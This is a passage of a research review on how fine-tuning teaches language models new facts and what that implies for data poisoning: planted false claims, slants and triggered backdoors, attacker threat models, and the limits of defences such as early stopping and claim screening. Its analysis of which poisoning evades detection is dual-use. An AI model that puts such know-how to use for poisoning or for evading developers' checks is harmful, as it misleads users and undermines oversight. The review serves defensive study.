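# How readily language models learn new facts from fine-tuning, and what that means for data poisoning

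## Facts, behaviours and the poisoner's problem

Data poisoning is tampering with the text a machine-learning model learns from so that the finished model says or does something the tamperer chose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are an obvious target because they learn from far more text than anyone can read, most of it from the public web. It is less clear how much a poisoner can achieve. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, taught a model new facts late in its training and found that it learned them slowly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave models an unwanted habit with as few as 250 documents. An attempt to make a model repeat one particular falsehood might resemble either case, and how dangerous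 it is depends a good deal on which one.

### How a model comes to know a fact

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a corpus that can contain trillions of tokens. After each batch of text, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. The algorithm has no information about whether a passage is true, so a false sentence changes the weights in the same way as a true one.

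The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at following requests. Fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues describe the usual order in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate a modest number of high-quality answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a scoring system steers it towards the kind people prefer.

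An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. Pretraining often lasts only one epoch. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained their models for a single epoch on 100 billion tokens. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to repeat. Gekhman and colleagues' model usually did best after 5 to 10 epochs, and they continued some runs to 50, by which point it answered every training question correctly. A sentence that appears once in the training data may therefore change the weights only once during pretraining but 50 times during fine-tuning.

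A model stores facts in its weights, but not as a list. In the simplest account, which *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents as an idealised case, the network merges "Michael" and "Jordan" into one internal feature that stands for the basketball player, and the weights leading out of that feature add "plays basketball" to whatever the model computes next. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found a messier process in real models. They gave two models of 8 billion weights prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and looked for a set of layers that was enough to produce the answer "German", but only if every layer in the set was kept. In all the other layers, they substituted the activity from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is English. For most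 facts, the set held several layers with gaps between them, and at least one other set could also produce the answer. A poisoner who wants the model to answer "Dutch" may therefore have to change more than one route, though the experiment did not try to alter any facts.

Researchers find out what a model knows by asking it questions, because nobody can look a fact up in the weights. Gekhman and colleagues put each question to their model in ten different prompts. For each prompt they took the model's top answer and drew 16 more at random, which gave 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as highly known if all ten top answers were right, as known to a lesser degree if the right answer turned up less regularly, and as unknown if it never turned up. About 36% of the questions in their dataset fell into the unknown group. By this working definition, a new fact is one that the model never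 states correctly in 170 tries before the training in question. That is good evidence that the model doesn't know the fact, but not quite proof.

### Four things a poisoner may want

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker wrote or altered. A harmless case would be a page falsely stating that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, an example from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be any string that ordinary users hardly ever type, such as an invented surname. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the model writes in English but switches to German when the trigger appears.

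Attackers who poison training data can have quite different aims. One may want to plant a claim about a subject that is new to the model. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) uses test facts of this type, for example that the mother tongue of Sylvan Myrthil, an invented person, is Sylvan. No earlier answer competes with such a claim. Another attacker may want to plant a claim that contradicts a fact the model has already learned, such as that the French actress Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking English. This claim has to displace the existing answer.

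Clemente and colleagues compared the two directly by training models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more, which were either brand new or in conflict with existing knowledge. When training could adjust all the weights, the conflicting facts took twice as many epochs to learn, and learning them destroyed much of the model's unrelated knowledge. Learning the brand-new facts left most of it intact. The size of the effect may not carry over to a large model whose pretraining data repeated a fact thousands of times, because the models tested were GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small and old by today's standards, and the researchers had taught them the first 2,000 facts by fine-tuning. The result is still enough reason to treat claims that are new to a model separately from claims that contradict what it has learned.

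A third aim is to make a model favour one of two options, such as HP printers over Epson printers in Zhang and colleagues' example. The model has already learned about both brands, so the poisoner only has to shift its preference. Zhang and colleagues class both this and false factual comparisons, like the one between the two rivers, as belief manipulation. They count a success when the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. This is a less demanding test than whether the model asserts a falsehood unprompted, so results on such comparisons are weaker evidence about planted claims than the word "belief" suggests.

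The fourth aim is a behaviour, meaning a way of responding that need not involve any claim about the world, such as switching language, producing gibberish or obeying a request the model would otherwise refuse. In these experiments behaviours usually have a trigger, whereas claims and slants usually don't and so reach every user who asks about the topic.

### Why a behaviour might be cheaper to plant

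Both kinds of claim need content that the model lacks. Pretraining did not link Sylvan Myrthil to any language, so further training has to build that link. By contrast, a model that switches to German on cue could already produce German, so training only has to connect the cue to that ability.

This reasoning draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, a wider view of fine-tuning which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects among them. An early version appears in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), which describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay largely unchanged. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the current case: about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a base model into an assistant,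 the changes fall mainly on words that carry style, and forcing in new knowledge at this stage makes hallucination worse.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put numbers on the idea. They define the complexity of a task *T*, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a target score δ:

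C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the model Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on a test of school mathematics. None of the base models tested scored above 30% without such a program. This is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. It is weaker evidence about how difficult poisoning would be, because the shortest programs are mostly well-chosen prompts, which don't change the model's weights.

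*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 76% to 91% on the same kind of test by adjusting 13 numbers. One theory in the paper is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style of answering. When the model was trained on written solutions instead, adjusting 13 numbers raised its score only to 83%, and matching the reinforcement-learning result took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. The 83% result is more relevant to poisoning, because poisoners supply text.

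*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. It found that performance on mathematics, coding and other skills keeps rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, and that suitable post-training makes a model much better at using new knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer part of this objection by including the target score in their definition, so that a task can be easy to do well but hard to do perfectly.

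A single fact contains little information. Picking one answer out of a thousand candidates takes about ten bits, far fewer than any program in the experiments above. So if claims are harder to plant than behaviours, the amount of information cannot be the reason. The reason would have to be that gradient steps reuse an existing pathway more easily than they build a new one that works from every direction a question might come. The distinction between claims and behaviours is still blurry, because a backdoor also needs a new link, from trigger to response, and a model that has only learned to emit one sentence after one question has learned a behaviour, whatever the sentence states.

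So the claim that behaviours are easier to plant than facts is a hypothesis. If it is right, planting a claim should take more examples than planting a behaviour with the same reliability. A claim that contradicts what the model knows should also take more examples than a claim about something new to it. A slant should take closer to the number needed for a behaviour. If a few hundred documents can plant a false fact that survives rewording and later training, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

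### Three attackers

The difficulty of poisoning a model also depends on how much of the training the attacker controls. Someone who runs the training controls the data, their order, the number of epochs and the objective. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call tampering with the training procedure model poisoning, and reserve data poisoning for attackers who alter only the data that someone else trains on. Full control is a practical threat where developers build on other people's models. For judging difficulty, it is mainly useful as a limiting case, because an attacker with less control is unlikely to instil a claim that one with full control could not.

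A second attacker contributes examples to a fine-tuning set. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes an outside data supplier who provides a small fraction of the examples and cannot alter the model, the training settings or users' later prompts. This attacker has an advantage because the examples arrive late in training, compete with little other data and may repeat over several epochs. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that the feasibility of doing so has been studied less than the feasibility of poisoning the web.

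The third attacker can only put text on the public web. Hu and colleagues assume that this attacker's documents make up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and that the attacker cannot control where they appear in the corpus and knows nothing about the model's design. The developer then applies supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. With a single epoch of pretraining, any repetition must come from the attacker's own documents, and whatever the model learns from them must survive the later training.

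Attackers of this kind seem to exist. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes in bulk, apparently to influence language models. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the public web archive Common Crawl, a common source of training data, held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A model does not necessarily learn what is in the archive. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned most of the Pravda pages, because the one it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has training data that end in 2023, before those pages existed. In tests of older propaganda, the model completed one article from the Russian broadcaster RT, archived at least 17 times, almost word for word, but DFRLab could extract nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Even if a model can recite an article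 from its opening sentence, it may not assert the contents when someone asks.

Chatbots that search the web can also retrieve such pages while answering, without any training, so a chatbot repeating a Pravda story is not evidence that its weights have changed. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites an audit of four chatbots in which 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

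### Cost, reliability and side effects

The effort needed to poison a model depends on the number of poisoned examples, the number of tokens in them, and the number of times training must repeat them. Researchers report the number of examples either as a poison count, which is the absolute number, or as a poison rate, which is their share of the training data. A low rate can still require a large amount of poisoned data. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues mostly use, an attacker would need a billion poisoned tokens in a corpus of a trillion.

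The basic measure of reliability is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Studies define success differently. For their main figure, Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the planted action. If the attempts were independent, a model that took the action in 7% of them would score about 90%. This measure makes sense for an action that needs to happen only once to do its damage, but it would be far too generous for a planted claim, because a model that states a falsehood in one answer out of 32 contradicts it in most of the rest.

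A planted claim should also survive rewording, challenge and further training. To test rewording, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 versions of each question, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for the test. A user might challenge the claim by objecting to it or asking for the reasoning behind it. Fendley and colleagues call survival through further training "persistence", but the standard for this varies too. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still has any measurable effect after post-training.

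Side effects are errors elsewhere that could give the attack away. For backdoors, researchers check that the model behaves normally without the trigger, and Souly and colleagues also test strings that resemble the trigger. For planted claims, the natural check is to test the model on held-out facts, which it already knew and which researchers leave out of fine-tuning, to see what it has forgotten. In these experiments, a wrong answer about something the model had learned before fine-tuning counts as a hallucination. A developer who runs routine tests before release may notice a rise in such errors without ever asking about the planted claim.

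## The 2024 experiment: new facts are learned late and at a cost

Gekhman and colleagues tested a suspicion that researchers had held for about three years without much evidence. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described a problem with training a model to imitate an expert who knows more than it does. The expert writes confidently because of knowledge that never appears in the text. To reproduce that text, the model has to guess what the expert knew and write as confidently as if it knew it too.

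John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a talk on truthfulness that The Decoder reported. He pictured a pretrained network as containing something like a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the network to turn that graph into answers. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, a training question about it teaches the model to answer from the graph. But training the model to answer "Solo" when the graph lacks the title of the Han Solo spin-off teaches it to give answers that aren't in the graph.

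Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible outcomes in the second case. The model might simply memorise the question with its answer, which Goldberg thought harmless but not very useful, or it might learn more generally to make up answers. Some commenters on the post were unconvinced. One cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which supervised fine-tuning seemed to reduce hallucination. Another argued that the picture of a fixed knowledge graph only makes sense if fine-tuning leaves most of the weights unchanged, and that training all of them would add the new facts just as pretraining does.

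### Four grades of knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues trained all the weights of the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in a family of Google models. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" Each entry links a subject to an answer through a relation, such as "located in" or "founded by". They picked 12 relations at random for training and the main test, and kept 7 others for a second test on unrelated kinds of fact. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the model couldn't learn a test answer from the training set.

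To grade a fact, they used the ten prompts and 170 answers described earlier. Each prompt opened with four solved questions of the same kind, because a base model needs examples before it answers in the right format. The top answer came from greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. For the other 16 answers, they drew tokens at random with a bias towards the probable ones. They then sorted the facts into four grades:

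| Grade | Ten top answers | 160 random answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all right | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | some right | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | none right | at least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
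| Unknown | none right | none right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, which could understate what a model knew. The researchers read 100 non-matching answers and found that 90 were wrong. The rest were rewordings or were more or less specific than the reference. They also checked test questions graded unknown. After fine-tuning on other questions, the model answered at most 3.2% of these correctly, so few of the questions graded unknown were about facts the model could have recalled with a little help.

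Every training set had 6,142 questions and the same mix of relations. Only the share of unknown facts varied. With 128 questions per batch, an epoch took about 48 gradient steps, and the full 50 epochs took about 2,400. After each epoch, the researchers scored the model on a separate development set. Early stopping means keeping the version with the best development score instead of training to the end.

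The researchers measured hallucination by accuracy on the test set. The model didn't know the answers to about a third of the test questions at the start and never learned them, so any drop in accuracy had to come almost entirely from questions whose answers it had known.

### Harmless until fitted

A training example counts as fitted once the model answers its question correctly. In every mixture, PaLM 2-S had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones by early stopping. As training continued and the model fitted more of the unknown examples, its accuracy on other questions fell.

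A set with more unknown examples also has fewer known ones, and that shortage alone might explain the loss of accuracy. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples and trained on what was left. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full sets did worse than those trained on the reduced sets, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of unknown examples. So the unknown examples did almost no harm until the models learned them, which is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's view that memorising them is harmless.

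Accuracy fell most when every training example was unknown, from 37.5% with early stopping to 25.8% after 50 epochs. These overall figures understate the loss because they include questions the model could never answer. On highly known facts, which the model had answered correctly under all ten prompts before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A model trained only on maybe-known facts barely changed in overall accuracy, from 43.6% to 43.2%.

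Accuracy also fell on the seven relations that never appeared in training, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training set. Learning where obscure places are located can therefore make a model worse at identifying who founded a company. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the core experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The models again fit the known facts first, and held-out accuracy then dropped, by about 15 points in the paper's main setting.

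A model can know a fact more or less well, and the harm from fine-tuning on it varies accordingly. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) built two training sets in which the answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but the subjects were famous in one set and obscure in the other. On questions with different answers, the model trained on famous subjects scored 44.5% and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. Without fine-tuning, the score was 20.1%, so even the obscure facts helped teach the model how to respond. On ordinary question sets, training on the better-known half of the data worked at least as well as training on all of it.

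Using only the best-known facts is not necessarily best, however. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, a model fine-tuned only on highly known facts scored 40.5% with early stopping, against 43.6% for one fine-tuned on maybe-known facts. This is probably compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' result. Highly known and maybe-known facts together make up 47% of EntityQuestions, so a "better-known half" would contain plenty of both, although Ghosal and colleagues ranked facts by the popularity of their subjects rather than by sampling answers.

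Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", using a fine-tuning set that was half known and half unknown. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the new labels, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered at both points, while the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. This stopped the decline in accuracy, but at early stopping the relabelled model answered only about 36% of all test questions correctly (61.8% of 58.7%), compared with 43% without relabelling. It answered about 22% of the test questions wrongly, compared with 57% without relabelling.

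Relabelling may work for the reason that Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had proposed two months earlier in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argued that a model can't easily learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns the single spread of answers that best fits them all and uses it for later unfamiliar questions. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with only B or C as the answer to the unfamiliar ones. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's answers came to an even split between B and C. When they relabelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model gave that reply mostly to unfamiliar questions. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen examples, it gave that reply regardless of familiarity.

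This suggests that poisoning could have an unintended side effect. If a false answer appears in many unfamiliar training examples, the model could start giving it as a default guess on questions unrelated to the planted claim. A few poisoned examples among many ordinary ones would affect the default guess only slightly.

### Predicting the damage

Gekhman and colleagues put a number on the harm with a linear regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best fits a set of measurements. They recorded test accuracy after every epoch for every mixture, together with how many known and unknown examples the model had fitted by then. The result was:

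accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known examples fitted) − 8.3 × (share of unknown examples fitted)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set, and accuracy is in percentage points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For the seven unrelated relations, the corresponding numbers in the formula are 36.2, 3.2 and −3.0.

For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, when the model has fitted all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Once the model has fitted the unknown half as well, the prediction drops by 8.3 × 0.5 to 36.4%. The measured figures were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at the end. The formula is too low at both points, but its predicted loss of 4.15 points is very close to the measured 4.2. It is less accurate for a set made up entirely of unknown facts, where it predicts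 a loss of at most 8.3 points and the model lost 11.7.

Suppose a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples contains 100 false facts and the model learns them all. This is an extrapolation, since Gekhman and colleagues used neither false facts nor sets of that size. If the formula still held, the false facts would reduce accuracy by 8.3 × 0.001, or 0.0083 points. That is less than one extra mistake on the main test, which had 10,481 questions worth about 0.0095 points each.

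The number of new facts may matter more than their share. But by the same formula, 100 new facts in a set of 6,142 would still lower the score by only about 0.14 points, or 14 questions. The standard error of a 40% score on a test of this length is about half a point, so a developer would have trouble distinguishing even that loss from chance.

The formula could also be wrong for small shares. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth, and taught a model some of these facts before fine-tuning. They then replaced between 5% and 100% of the fine-tuning facts about one attribute with new ones. When they kept the remaining known facts about that attribute in the set, accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply as they replaced more. When they removed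 those known facts, leaving only new ones about the attribute, even small amounts did severe damage. The smallest amount they tried was less than 2% of the whole fine-tuning set, and a formula based on overall share would predict very little harm from that. Planted claims about a kind of fact that the training set otherwise leaves out might therefore cause more visible damage than the 0.0083 points suggest.

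Even so, a developer who teaches a model thousands of new facts can expect to see the effect in its accuracy, while a hundred planted claims would probably leave general accuracy looking normal. Measuring general accuracy is therefore a poor way to look for planted claims.

### From true facts to planted claims

All the facts in the experiment were true, to the extent that Wikidata is accurate. Gekhman and colleagues considered inventing facts, which would have made it easier to be sure they were new, but explain in an appendix why they decided against it. Facts about invented subjects cover only a small part of what a model might have to learn, because most new facts concern subjects it has already come across. False facts about real subjects may contradict what the model has already learned. A model taught that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, has probably already learned that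 he was born in Honolulu, so the experiment would measure how it replaces a fact rather than how it acquires one.

The experiment is most informative about a case between these two, in which the model may know the subject but doesn't know the answer. A false answer should then be about as easy to learn as a true one, because the training algorithm processes both in the same way. The false answer might be slightly harder to learn if the model has a faint trace of the true one that didn't show up in 170 attempts. The experiment provides no direct evidence about claims that contradict firm knowledge, but Clemente and colleagues' results on GPT-2 and GPT-J suggest that such claims take longer to learn and do more damage.

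Each fact also appeared as a single question and answer, worded the same way every time, and counted as learned when the model could answer that exact question. The experiment did not test whether the model would give the same answer to a differently worded question, use the fact in an argument, or defend it when challenged. A poisoner would usually need at least the first of these. Wording also affects how quickly a model learns a fact, so planting a claim will not always take 50 epochs.

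How much slow learning hinders an attacker depends on who the attacker is. Someone who runs the training can continue until the model has learned everything, as it did here even when all 6,142 examples were new. An outside contributor to a fine-tuning set does not control when training stops. If the developer stops after 5 to 10 epochs, the model will not have learned most claims that appear once per epoch. That is a real obstacle, but the experiment measured it for thousands of separate facts with one example each and did not test many examples supporting the same claim.

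Other reasons for caution are that the researchers used a single model and short factual questions, without the mix of writing, coding and conversation that developers normally include in fine-tuning. However, they reached the same conclusions when they made the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, ten times higher or ten times lower.

### Stopping early and screening the data

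Early stopping is the easiest defence, since developers often monitor a development score anyway. In this experiment it prevented nearly all the damage that the unknown facts would have caused. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well when a model learns many tasks at once and each has a different best stopping point. It can also fail against poisoning, because the development score depends on the bulk of the data and a few planted claims will hardly change it. If the model learns those claims early, developers will see no reason in the score to stop sooner.

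The alternative is to remove facts the model doesn't already know from the fine-tuning data. In the experiment, this did not reduce accuracy at early stopping, and it prevented most of the later decline. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also tried to keep their instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. Filtering is laborious, though. Even with short questions, it required grading more than 15 million answers for the whole dataset, and a typical training answer is a paragraph that contains many facts.

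*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to such answers with knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, which limits the factual content of the training answers to the base model's existing knowledge. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into claims. For every factual claim, a stronger "teacher" model writes five questions, the base model answers each one twice, and the teacher judges whether the answers support or contradict the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions draw a supporting answer and no more than two draw a contradicting one. The teacher then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

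They tested Recall Rewrite on 3,468 conversations with a Qwen model of 4 billion weights, which could recall 79.4% of the factual claims. They then asked for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims made by the model trained on the original answers, and 56.2% of those made by the model trained on the rewritten ones. Much of this gain came from saying less, since the second model refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 for the first, and made 2,561 supported claims instead of 5,061. A simpler method, which drops claims to which the base model gives a low probability, reached 45.1% with 3 refusals and almost no loss of supported claims.

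In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training set fixed and varied only the share of known claims. On the biographies, 51.8% of the model's claims had support when all the factual claims in training were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. A half-unknown set did about as much harm as a fully unknown one, so the relationship does not look linear. The test had no settings between zero and half unknown, the range in which any realistic poisoning would fall. If the drop were spread evenly over that range, one unknown claim in a thousand would lower the share of supported claims by about 0.02 percentage points, far too little to notice.

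Other recent methods also adjust the training or filter the data based on what the model already knows. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) estimates how well the model knows each training example, uses that estimate to guide fine-tuning, and adds a special token for expressing uncertainty. It also describes KaFT, a 2025 method for multiple-choice questions that weights examples according to conflicts between the training answer and the model's own knowledge. *PRISM* (2026) mentions NOVA, which filters instruction data by how familiar it is to the model.

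These methods are meant to reduce honest mistakes, but screening claim by claim should also work against some poisoning. It doesn't depend on a visible loss of accuracy, so it could remove a single planted claim as easily as a thousand. Claims that contradict the model's knowledge should stand out most, because the base model's answers will conflict with them. But screening can't show a developer that an attack has taken place. If the base model fails to recall a fifth of ordinary claims, as in Becker and colleagues' data, then 100 planted claims among 100,000 would be mixed in with about 20,000 harmless ones. A developer who is fine-tuning a model to teach it new facts could not throw all of those away.

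The screen also checks claims against the base model's recall rather than the truth. If an attacker has already planted a falsehood in pretraining, the base model may recall it consistently, and Recall Rewrite would keep it as known. Becker and colleagues also tested Evidence Rewrite, which checks the base model's answers against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported claims. This method would be less vulnerable to such planted falsehoods, but it raised the share of supported claims in biographies to only 42.3%.

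Neither method is designed to catch planted behaviours. Recall Rewrite is meant to preserve the style and structure of each answer, and any content that doesn't rely on factual knowledge. A poisoned example that teaches a model to switch from English to German may contain no unknown fact, in which case nothing in it would trigger the screen.

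## Why learning new facts damages old ones

The new facts in the 2024 experiment did not contradict anything the model had already learned. Yet after learning facts such as where Benedict is located, the model got worse at answering unrelated questions, like who founded Science of Mind. Researchers have since looked for the cause, which affects how much a planted claim would disrupt a model's other answers. If learning new facts changes how a model answers questions in general, a planted claim could affect its answers on any subject. If new facts interfere with similar ones, the claim should mostly affect answers on closely related subjects.

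### Old knowledge fails before new knowledge arrives

To observe how a model learns facts from the start, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model of 44 million weights only on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers used 25 sentence patterns for each attribute and held back 5 of them from training for each person. They tested the model only on the held-back patterns, so it couldn't score well by reciting memorised sentences.

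Learning went through three phases. The model very quickly learned general statistics, such as which universities occur in the biographies. Its performance then plateaued at the level expected from knowing the list of universities but not who attended which one. It started to link people to their attributes only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model's attention layers learn which positions in the text to take information from. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, for instance from a person's name to the point where the model must produce their university. Feed-forward layers process whatever has arrived at each position, and earlier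 research suggests that they work rather like a lookup table from subjects to facts. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training and supplied the attention patterns of a model that had already passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

They also tested the model on 16,000 people who appeared in none of the biographies. For these strangers, the best prediction spreads the probability over all the universities. Shortly after the plateau, the model instead began to favour particular wrong answers. It was less confident about strangers than about people it had learned about, so the two cases remained partly distinguishable. But the overconfidence appeared at the same time as the knowledge, before any fine-tuning.

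The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred gradient steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer training, the model did learn about the new people. Zucchet and colleagues think the collapse happens because the model starts out giving high probability to wrong answers about every new person, and the many steps needed to correct these errors also damage its memory of the original people.

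Mixing biographies of the original people back into the fine-tuning data, known as replay, reduced the final loss and helped the model recover, but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training alone did not cause the drop. In another run, the model had seen 8,000 people eight times as often as 120,000 others, and answered correctly for only about half of the 120,000. Fine-tuning on that group raised the figure to nearly 70% with no sudden collapse.

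Attention patterns hardly changed while the model was losing its old knowledge. A toy network that had no attention layers and had memorised 8,192 random pairs also lost old pairs quickly and learned new ones slowly. Zucchet and colleagues therefore place most of the damage in the feed-forward layers. Some of the old knowledge survived the collapse, since the model still gave some correct answers about the original people and, in some runs, partly recovered without any replay.

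In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, the unknown examples did almost no harm until the model had fitted them. The make-up of the training data may explain the difference. Most of Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning sets contained many facts that the model had already learned, which would have acted as a form of replay, whereas Zucchet and colleagues' basic fine-tuning set contained only people who were new to the model. Zucchet and colleagues' model was also tiny and had learned only biographies. A few planted claims in an ordinary fine-tuning set would be closer to the 2024 conditions.

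### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment with a stricter measure. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out facts that were all highly known. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. A model trained only on the known facts stayed at about 96%.

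They considered three explanations. One is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, including those it has no basis for answering, so it may learn a habit of giving answers that don't rest on its knowledge. Schulman feared something similar. If this habit were the only cause, any set of unknown facts should do about the same harm, regardless of the subjects' names.

New facts may also push out old ones because a network has a finite number of weights and therefore limited capacity. If so, the losses should be spread widely and grow with the number of new facts, again regardless of the names.

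The last explanation is interference. A model represents similar subjects by similar patterns of internal activity, so changing its answer about one subject also changes its answers about similar ones. If this is right, the damage to old facts should depend heavily on the names in the new ones.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The questions and the training were otherwise the same, and the number of facts ranged from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the new facts in every case. With a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points. When the names were codes, accuracy fell by between 0 and 4 points, regardless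 of the number of facts.

At a million facts, the loss stayed between 38 and 41 points for name-like places and at about 4 points for coded ones, even when invented country names or codes replaced the real countries in the answers. A shortage of capacity can't explain the gap between the two kinds of place, because a million codes take up room too. A general habit of answering can't easily explain it either, because the model had to answer just as many questions about the coded places, and it had no prior answers to those.

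Kaplan and colleagues then created intermediate cases by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For each kind of name, they then trained a separate model on 10,000 facts.

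| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The losses are larger where the similarity is greater, which is good evidence for interference. The kind of similarity that matters is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues call it semantic, but "Bergadena" has no meaning beyond looking like a place name, and it also shares spelling with real names.

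### How a fact about Bergadena reaches Milan

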